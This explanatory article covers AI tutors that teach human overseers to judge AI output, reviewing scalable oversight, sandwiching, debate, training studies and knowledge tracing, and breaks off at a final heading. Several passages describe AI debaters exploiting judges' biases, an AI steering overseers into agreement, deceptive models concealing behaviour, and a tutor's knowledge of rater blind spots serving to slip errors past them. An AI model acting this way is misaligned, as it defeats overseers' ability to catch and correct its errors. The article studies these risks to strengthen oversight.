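# AI tutors for human overseers: teaching people to evaluate AI without steering their verdicts

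## What is tutoring for overseers, and why might oversight need it?

An AI tutor for overseers is an AI system that teaches people to judge the work of AI systems. An overseer is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output or behaviour helps to train, approve, correct or stop that system. Many overseers are raters, who score individual outputs, usually in large numbers and often for pay. Others are engineers who approve code that an AI wrote, or radiologists who check an AI's reading of a scan. Overseers increasingly face work they cannot fully assess. One remedy is to help them judge the item at hand. Another is tutoring, which aims to improve their own judgment so that they reach better verdicts later without AI help.

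Suppose a rater is marking sentences from an AI's answers as correct or incorrect, and the next one is "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." This is false, because Curie won her physics prize in 1903 and her 1911 prize was for chemistry. But the sentence is fluent and specific, and the rater knows that she won a physics prize and half remembers 1911 as one of her years. With forty more sentences to get through, the rater may well mark it correct.

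### How a verdict reaches the AI

That verdict becomes training data. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes how developers ask people a large number of questions, train a model on the answers, and then optimise the AI system to score well according to that model. If raters accept the false Curie sentence as readily as a true one, training does not favour the truth. If they prefer it to a correct but hedged sentence, training pushes the AI towards confident errors. This can happen without any intention to deceive. As Irving and Askell pointed out, a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best.

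The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, treats the problem as systematic human error. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. Errors that most raters share don't cancel out over thousands of verdicts the way random ones tend to, and training can amplify them.

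Verdicts can also decide whether an AI's work goes ahead. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, stops to ask its user for approval, or a change to a program waits until an engineer accepts it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers need both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to act. Rules like Article 14 do not guarantee that overseers have both. A tutor could supply some of the understanding, but it cannot give a reviewer more authority or more time.

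Overseers' approvals can also affect training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer accepts a plan because its rationale reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the system shifts towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those make the next overseer less careful. This is a position paper, and the full loop is a hypothesis assembled from separate findings on fatigue, flattery and automation, though each link is plausible on its own.

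### Scalable oversight and the sandwich

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the result unaided. The term also covers the methods researchers propose for solving it. These methods are hard to study because no one can tell whether a method worked without being able to judge the output.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, called sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a research programme. The experimenter picks a task on which the AI is more capable than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. Non-experts then try to get dependable work out of the AI without help from the experts or their writings. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts check whether they are right. In the Curie case,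 the rater is the non-expert, the AI knows a great deal about Nobel prizes but mixes up the facts, and a historian of science checks the results. If the method fails, the researchers revise it and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt without experts to correct it, since with more capable systems there may be none.

Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version, with answer keys in place of experts and conversation as the only method. Five people answered 100 exam questions from many subjects, and another five answered 100 questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. The researchers excluded one person from each group who outscored the model without its help. With the model's help, the rest beat the model's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

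A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), makes that result less encouraging. It found that people were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond a single turn. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But part of the gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. A person and a model can outperform either alone this way without the person getting better at spotting bad answers, and the advantage shrinks as models learn what people already know.

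### Help now, learning later

A rater might have to judge the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. An AI that shows the rater the 1911 prize record is giving assistance, which is help with the item under judgment, such as evidence, a critique or a suggested verdict. Tutoring is AI instruction that aims to improve how a person judges later items without the AI. A tutor might explain that Curie won a physics prize and won a prize in 1911, but that these were different prizes, then have the rater practise on similarly constructed sentences. This requires known-answer items, whose correct verdicts someone has established independently of the tutor. The rater then judges a new sentence, about a treaty or a vaccine, without help. If the rater checks whether the name and date belong together there too, the skill has transferred, meaning that it works on items unlike those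 in the practice set. Evaluative skill is the ability to tell good work from flawed work on new items, and only a test without AI help can measure it.

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which a teacher can observe during training, from learning, which is a relatively permanent change in understanding or skill. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed the research and concluded that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game scored in discs. AI help significantly raised players' scores while they had it, but in later rounds without it they scored only 0.25 more discs per game than a comparison group (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), which is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss. Yet they rated their own success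 significantly higher. Playing a game is somewhat different from fact-checking, but the finding is a reason not to rely on asking overseers whether they have improved.

What counts as learning also depends on the comparison. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which people judge new claims without AI some time after practice. Those who practised get 70% right, whether or not they had an AI, and those who did no extra practice get 60%. Having the AI on had added 20 points during the practice session, but that advantage was gone by the later test. People did learn something from practising with the AI, since they scored 10 points higher than those who did no extra practice, but they would have learned just as much from practising without it.

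Tutoring can lead to skill, dependence or steering. A dependent person judges well with the AI but no better than before, or worse, without it. Steering moves a person's verdicts in a direction the tutor favours without improving their ability to tell good work from flawed work. The invented figures below show how each outcome would look for a rater who judges 50 true and 50 false sentences.

| | True sentences passed | False sentences passed | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
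|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Skill, tested without the AI | 45 | 10 | 85 |
| Dependence, with the AI | 45 | 10 | 85 |
| Dependence, without the AI | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Steering, tested without the AI | 48 | 28 | 70 |

The steered rater is right as often as before, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the steering, but the rater now accepts eight more of the AI's false sentences. Over-reliance is a separate failure, in which a person follows AI help when it is wrong and so does worse than with no help. It can happen on a single item, to someone no one has tried to teach.

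### From superjudges to the current agenda

The idea of training the judge goes back at least to Irving and Askell in 2019. They wrote about debate, in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They suspected that with a judge above some threshold of ability, honest arguments would win and the judge would reach answers they could not have reached alone, but that with a judge below it, the debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases. This was an intuition, and they did not know whether most people are above the threshold.

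So they asked, among other things, "Can we train people to be better judges?" They drew on forecasting, where brief training in probability had improved people's predictions even a year or two later, and hoped researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. They also recognised that people most need good judgment on questions with no answer key, but experimenters can measure it only on questions that have one. Training on known-answer items therefore helps only if the ability generalises, and they listed whether it does as a separate open question.

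In one informal trial of debate, two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question in a way that was easy to correct, but the honest debater never found out. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout. A tutor is in the honest debater's position. Without a learner model, a running estimate of what the person knows, misunderstands and is ready to learn, a tutor can give correct explanations that the person learns nothing from.

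AISI's agenda builds on that paper. It assumes that the model has more expertise than its raters and that someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs. Its research questions include whether confident raters should count for more, whether people judge better after discussing an item with each other, which questions to the strong model expose its mistakes, and whether people ignore help from weaker AIs or follow it slavishly. The agenda also calls for trials of oversight methods with human participants, because earlier trials exposed debaters who won through ambiguous language or through arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Nearly all of this concerns assisting raters or pooling their verdicts. Teaching comes up mainly in one narrow question, whether people can learn how much time to spend on a given choice.

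### Reviewers are falling behind

The clearest figures on overseers' workload come from software, where one engineer traditionally reads another's proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects.

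Other firms have reacted differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 of them and found that after AI agents arrived, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, had written that most teams fall back on rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's November update. According to Woodruff, the update covers 655 firms, where the time from submission to approval rose by 56% with no significant change in bug reports. Human review failed to keep pace at these firms, as it did at the one company where it became less thorough. The larger sample is better evidence of what is typical, although firms that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined.

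The same update also reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, which matters more for tutoring. If review depends on such people, the shortage is in understanding, which hiring does not quickly produce. More AI assistance may not produce it either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded teams may be more likely to use AI review.

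However, tutoring takes time from reviewers who are already behind, so it does not solve the problem of volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead proposes limiting how much material enters review, arguing that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. One of its examples is scientific peer review, where about one in twenty papers accepted at two 2025 conferences contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Catching such references requires time more than skill. Tutoring is worth the time when reviewers do examine an item and still misjudge it, as with the Curie sentence.

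### Why keep people judging at all

One reason to train human reviewers, even if AI reviewers can handle the volume, is that an AI judge can share the faults of the AI it judges, and someone has to establish that it does not. Recchia and colleagues describe a dependency trap in which people most want AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgment to be confident that the AI remains reliable there. Mitchell and colleagues add that human feedback can correct a system only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures of how good the oversight was. Some verdicts also concern what people value or what is fair, and there human judgment is part of the standard, so AI cannot fully replace it.

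These arguments support keeping some people who can check the automated checkers and notice when the standard has slipped, but they do not show that a person must look at every output. The group could be small, but its members would need more skill than a rater who approves sentences all day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work itself erodes skill. They recommend regular practice without AI, and training on what errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output.

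As of December 2026, few trials have directly tested whether an AI could give overseers that training. Trattner's paper comes close by offering a protocol for such trials with people who check claims, but its small illustrative study cannot establish whether anyone's skill carried over. Most of the relevant evidence is indirect and comes from studies of students with AI tutors, [raters with AI help on screen](), and people in experiments on chatbot persuasion.

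## Can people be taught to judge well, even beyond their own expertise?

Psychologists and military trainers taught people to judge better long before anyone proposed it for overseers of AI. Several of their trials tested people without help, on new cases, and sometimes months after the lesson, which makes them a useful place to start. But the teachers in those trials already knew the right answers or could wait to find them out. An AI tutor might have to teach people to judge work that neither they nor anyone nearby can fully check.

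### Short courses in forecasting and bias

In 2011 the US intelligence community began a series of forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to short training in probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes the first two years. The training warned forecasters about common biases and taught them to start from a reference class. For the leader question, that meant looking up how often leaders in similar positions lose office within a few months before adjusting for the news.

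*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that over four years of forecasting tournaments, a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The Brier score measures accuracy. In its simplest form, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't.

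That gain is modest, but the training took only an hour, and the questions were about elections, wars and markets that the course had not covered. Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved both calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated when events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that go on to happen than to events that don't. Resolution is closer to evaluative skill, because a rater who simply grew more doubtful about everything might become better calibrated without getting better at telling a false sentence about Marie Curie from a true one.

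Training against particular biases has also had lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which people either watched an instructional video or played a computer game that drew them into biased judgments, then gave them personal feedback and practice. The biases included confirmation bias, which is seeking evidence that fits what one already believes, and anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting number pulls an estimate towards it. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The games' larger effect is some evidence that practice with feedback works better than explanation alone, though games and videos differ in other ways too.

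Testing people for bias right after a lesson about bias gives them a strong hint about what to watch for. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the hint by using an apparently unrelated business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The 290 graduate students played a training game either before or after the case. Those who had already played it were less likely to choose the worse option, which the most obvious evidence favoured. This is good evidence that what they learned in the game transferred to a business decision.

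The result is weaker evidence of evaluative skill because the case had one right answer, which was to hold back. Training that made people more cautious in general would have produced the same result. The students' written reasoning suggests that they did search less one-sidedly, but overseers would need some cases where the AI's work deserves approval and some where it does not.

### Practice on faults

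Finding a fault in a machine is closer to an overseer's work than forecasting is. *Sherlock* (1992) describes a tutor that Lesgold, Lajoie and colleagues built in the 1980s for US Air Force technicians who repaired the test equipment for F-15 electronics. Difficult faults were rare on the job, so a technician could work for years without seeing many of them. The tutor simulated the equipment, presented one hard fault after another, and gave hints when a trainee got stuck. An Air Force evaluation found that 20 to 25 hours of this practice was in many respects equivalent to about four years on the job. Serious errors in an AI's work may also be rare, and a tutor could gather them for practice in the same way.

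The US defence research agency DARPA commissioned a much larger project, the Digital Tutor, which trained Navy computer technicians through 16 weeks of full-time problem solving. In *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) compared its graduates with recruits from a 35-week classroom course and with technicians who averaged more than nine years' experience. Teams of tutored graduates solved 74% of the troubleshooting problems they attempted, against 52% for the experienced technicians and 38% for the classroom graduates. Each group had only a dozen people, and comparing whole courses cannot show which part of the tutoring worked. Even so, the tutored graduates' lead over the experienced technicians is hard to explain by chance.

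Both systems had an advantage that overseers often lack. When a technician replaces the right part, the equipment works again.

### When experience turns into skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who could assess a burning building almost at a glance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out why their views of experts differed so much, and found that they mostly agreed. Expert intuition is recognition, in which cues familiar from earlier situations bring the answer to mind. It can be reliable only if the cues have a stable relationship to what happens next and people have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn that relationship.

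Chess players and experienced nurses usually meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks do not, because public cues are poor predictors of which share will rise, so there is no pattern to learn even with years of practice. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to skill, since people can feel just as sure where they have none. Expertise is often patchy too. An auditor who is good at checking accounts may be poor at sensing fraud and not realize it.

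A rater who marks the Curie sentence correct usually never finds out that it was false. Thousands more such verdicts would make the rater faster and more confident but add little skill. A tutor can provide the missing feedback by mixing in known-answer items and explaining each result while the rater still remembers the reasoning. It has much less control over whether the model's errors contain cues that raters can learn. If a model's false sentences tend to join a real name to the wrong real date, raters can learn to look for that. If its errors have no recognisable pattern, the tutor can only teach raters how to check. And if the next model makes different errors, some of what raters learned about the old one will mislead them.

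People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. His predictions came true, which made him more confident in them. An overseer whose only feedback comes from the AI under review runs a similar risk. The AI praises the overseer for agreeing with it, so the overseer agrees more often, and both of their records improve without anyone learning whether the AI's work is good.

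### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides the most direct test of whether a teacher better than every human can teach people something no human knew. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

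Schut and colleagues first selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers assumed that some concept, such as gaining space or restricting an enemy piece, explains why it chooses that line over the others, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity.

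They found the direction by solving a small optimisation problem. Suppose z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse line, and v is the direction. They looked for the v whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step. This means the concept must be at least as present at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising the sum favours a v with few non-zero entries. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

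This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless for teaching, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions featuring the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on examples of the concept improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

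The researchers also filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then tested how well they could reconstruct each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which ruled out another 27.1% of those remaining. The concepts that passed are more characteristic of AlphaZero's play than of human play, though a human may still have thought of them before.

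The four pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, and first solved four puzzles per concept unaided. They then saw AlphaZero's calculated continuation for each of those puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again unaided. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages and puzzle totals imply the following counts.

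| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | about 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One concept illustrates what they may have learned. In an early puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then brought it back to that square. The grandmaster called this "clever". He or she had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards. On a different concept, another player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards. Players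 sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The study had no control group of grandmasters who saw ordinary puzzles or solved the second set without a lesson, so warming up could account for part of the gain. The researchers had made that comparison for the student networks but not for the humans. They also didn't test the players again after a delay or check whether their results in real games improved.

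For overseers, the scoring matters more than any of this. Players counted as improving when they agreed with the teacher more often. In chess that is a reasonable measure, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person and anyone who doubts its move can play the position out. But if an AI taught people to assess its own safety plans and then scored them by how often they agreed with it, we couldn't tell from the scores whether it had taught them to judge well or steered them into agreeing.

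### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go comes from a much larger sample. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within a few years professionals could study with superhuman programs at home. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a modern Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice.

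Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before. Professionals compete without a program's help, so their unaided play improved. But this is a trend in historical records, and no one assigned some players to study with AI and kept others from it. Part of the improvement could come from memorised openings, which would help little in an unfamiliar position. The new moves are some evidence that players weren't merely copying old patterns, though a move that is new to the records could still be copied from a program.

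Superhuman teachers can have serious weaknesses too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. The program found a way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo handled badly. Human experts could learn the method and beat such systems without a computer's help, although they would have lost an ordinary game. This may be the closest thing in either game to a tutored overseer, because people learned from one AI how to expose the mistakes of another that was much stronger than they were, and could confirm what they had learned by winning.

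### A tutor that pictures its pupil

AlphaZero could show grandmasters its calculations, but unlike a language model, it could not ask what had puzzled them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that ability to help people keep up with AI. Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models work, usually by inspecting their internals. In agentic interpretability, the model uses a long conversation to form a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, then draws on it to help the user understand the model better.

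That picture of the user is a learner model, though it may consist only of what the AI uses from earlier in the conversation. Kim and colleagues describe a hypothetical chess tutor, built on a language model, that might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and then design puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. The player could ask why a natural-looking move fails, which the four grandmasters could not do.

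Kim and colleagues do not report a trial of their proposal, and they explain why one would be difficult. The pupil's replies shape the lesson, so two people who start with the same tutor may have different conversations. Researchers could use language models as stand-ins for pupils in early tests, but a simulated pupil's progress is weak evidence that a person would learn anything. To measure human learning, Kim and colleagues suggest using a task outside the lessons, such as whether people debug a model faster.

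They also say that the approach depends on the model's cooperation. A friendly conversation with a deceptive model can leave out the behaviour that matters, so they recommend inspecting the model's internals instead when the stakes are high. They add that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. This problem is hard to avoid in oversight, because a tutor's information about which errors a rater tends to miss is also a guide to getting errors past that rater.

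Kim and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, which they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question the model while changing its internal workings, for example by switching off a component, and compare its explanations with what the change did. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control. This might suit a laboratory audit, but an ordinary rater has no access to a model's internals and would have to rely on someone else to do the test, or learn from a model other than the one under review.

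### Judging without an answer key

Every success so far has depended on some outside check, such as whether an event happened, a machine was fixed, or a game was won. Some of the most important judgments in AI safety have no such check. For example, a team deciding which of two research proposals to fund cannot look up which is better, and may not know even after the work is finished.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models make this kind of judgment. There was no answer key, so it used the preferences of experienced safety researchers as the standard. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs who discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence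 in both scores.

Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60% agreement, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models, including some released later, were indistinguishable from chance.

The 77% also needs care because it describes the cases on which experts were most likely to agree. When Baig and colleagues compared researchers' first impressions without filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Overall agreement was still close to chance after discussion, at 49%, but among judgments made with strong confidence it rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments were worth relying on, although the numbers of comparisons are small.

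The researchers also had little time. A reader of *TASTE* objected that they spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and that the best model wrote little and could not search the web, so neither the researchers nor the model could form a considered opinion. The timings in the paper support the ten-minute figure. More time might raise the experts' agreement, the models' scores, or both.

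Models do much better on questions that experiments can settle. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) reports a test in which models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, learning from each result before choosing the next experiment. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models designed studies that were better than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

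A tutor could therefore teach a safety researcher a lot about running experiments, but it is much less qualified to teach which proposal is better. It should not present its own preference as the correct answer. Even a model that matched the experts more often might have learned the wrong thing. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Many also changed their preferences when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A tutor with these habits could pass them on to its pupils.

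The recorded discussions show more clearly what is left to teach. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A tutor can help with both without holding a view on which proposal should win. It can have people restate a proposal before they score it, or give them practice at finding the earlier work a new idea depends on, and it could check their answers against the text.

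Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. No one can grade these predictions when they are made, but experiments have already answered many similar questions from past research. A tutor could present an old proposal, ask for a probability that the method worked, and then reveal the result. This is forecasting training that uses AI experiments instead of elections, and there is some reason to expect it to work. However, a researcher who becomes good at predicting published results may still be poor at predicting the behaviour of systems unlike any that exist.

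In 21% of disagreements, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In these cases, a tutor can show people which consideration most influences their verdict and whether they apply it consistently across proposals. If the tutor also teaches everyone the same weights, agreement will rise and the scores will look more reliable, but the researchers will be no better at telling good proposals from bad ones.

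## How does an AI tutor decide what to teach?

Raters and safety researchers need different lessons, but a tutor for either has to choose the next exercise for one particular person. In each cycle, the tutor sets a task, such as finding the mistake in a short biography, observes the attempt, and updates its learner model. It then chooses the next step, perhaps a hint or a worked example if the person is stuck, or a harder task if not. As the person improves, the tutor reduces its help until they can do the task alone.

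According to *Letting Tutor Personas "Speak Up" for LLMs* (Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), good human tutors give worked examples early on, ask questions that prompt learners to explain their thinking, give feedback on specific errors, and reduce their support as learners become more capable. Reducing support is especially important when teaching overseers. Someone who finds a mistake after a hint might not have found it alone, so a tutor that never stops giving hints can't tell whether that person could find mistakes without them.

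### Estimating a skill from answers

The classic learner model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. As the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) explains, it treats a skill as something a person either has or hasn't learned. The tutor cannot observe which, so it keeps a probability of mastery and revises it after every answer. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, set out the standard version, which has four parameters for each skill:

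- Initial knowledge (L₀) is the probability that the person has the skill before the first task.
- Learning (T) is the probability that someone without the skill acquires it from one task and the feedback on it.
- Slip (S) is the probability that someone with the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- Guess (G) is the probability that someone without the skill answers correctly anyway.

Let L be the current estimate of mastery, which starts at L₀. Bayes' rule turns it into a revised estimate, L′:

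After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top of each fraction is the chance that the person has the skill and gives that answer. The bottom adds the chance that they lack the skill and give the same answer. A separate step then allows for what the person learned from the task:

Next L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose a rater reads a ten-sentence answer about Marie Curie whose only error is dating her physics prize to 1911. The tutor could ask whether the answer contains an error or which sentence is wrong. Someone without the skill would guess the first correctly half the time (G = 0.50) and the second one time in ten (G = 0.10). If initial knowledge is 0.30 and the slip rate is 0.10, a correct yes/no verdict raises the knowledge estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44. Correctly locating the error raises it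 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The table adds the results for wrong answers and the learning step with T = 0.10.

| Question | Answer | Mastery after the answer | Mastery after the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Correct | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Is there an error? | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Which sentence is wrong? | Correct | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Which sentence is wrong? | Wrong | 0.05 | 0.14 |

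A tutor learns little from a correct verdict on its own. Leaving the learning step aside, it takes seven correct verdicts in a row to raise the estimated probability that the rater has the skill above 0.95, but only two correct answers about where the flaw is. A wrong verdict is more informative, because people with the skill rarely make mistakes, but it doesn't show what the rater misunderstood. So a tutor should ask where the flaw is, or why the rater thinks there is one.

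Verdicts are even less informative when a rater approves almost everything. Suppose people without the skill pass 80% of answers. When a rater passes a flawless answer, the guess rate is 0.80 and the estimate rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. When the rater rejects a flawed answer, the guess rate is 0.20 and the estimate rises to 0.66. A tutor that ignored this difference would mistake leniency for skill, especially if most of its practice items were good. Some versions of knowledge tracing would help because they allow each item its own guess and slip rates.

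The learning step raises the estimate whatever the person did. The rater who gives a wrong verdict ends at 0.17 instead of 0.08 only because the model gives each lesson a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. The standard model also leaves out forgetting. Badrinath and colleagues, whose software can include a forgetting rate, cite research in which students' answers got worse the longer they went without answering. The model would need that rate for an overseer who returns to ordinary work for a month between lessons.

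Developers usually estimate the parameters from many earlier students' records. For factoring polynomials, Badrinath and colleagues' software estimated initial knowledge of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26 from one set of records. To estimate them for overseers, someone would have to collect many people's answers to items whose correct answers are known.

### Reading the reasons

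Knowledge tracing requires someone to list the skills in advance and mark each answer right or wrong. A language model can also read the rater's explanation. Suppose the rater picks the right sentence but writes that Curie was a chemist and never won a physics prize. That false belief would lead the rater to reject a true sentence about her 1903 physics prize. A tutor built on a language model could infer the misconception, explain that Curie won prizes in both physics and chemistry, and offer the 1903 sentence next.

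In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied right answers reached through flawed reasoning, using 20,964 answers to school mathematics questions, each with a short written explanation. One pupil correctly worked out (−8) − (−5) as −3 by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the question contained negatives. The same method gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8). Only 1.6% of responses were of this kind, which makes them hard to find. The best model detected 84% of them but also flagged 18% of pupils whose reasoning was sound, so there were about eight false alarms for every real case.

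That would be a poor basis for reporting a pupil to a teacher, but it is less of a problem for a tutor, which can ask another question that a pupil with the suspected misconception would get wrong. Imran and Bulathwela propose this but have not tried the questions on pupils. The approach should suit overseers, since a false alarm takes a minute of their time and explaining a verdict is useful practice anyway. However, hidden misconceptions may be much more common among people who answer yes or no than among pupils who choose from several options.

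When an answer is wrong, the best models are good at working out why. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short program would do. Another AI model had written the questions so that each wrong answer matched a known misconception, such as the belief that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition, when it skips the second half if the first is false. Given one wrong answer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI described the misconception correctly 85 to 92% of the time, and picked it from a list of 30 options 92 to 98% of the time. Real people make mistakes that fit several explanations or none, so these figures are probably close to the upper limit for real learners.

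### Keeping track and adapting

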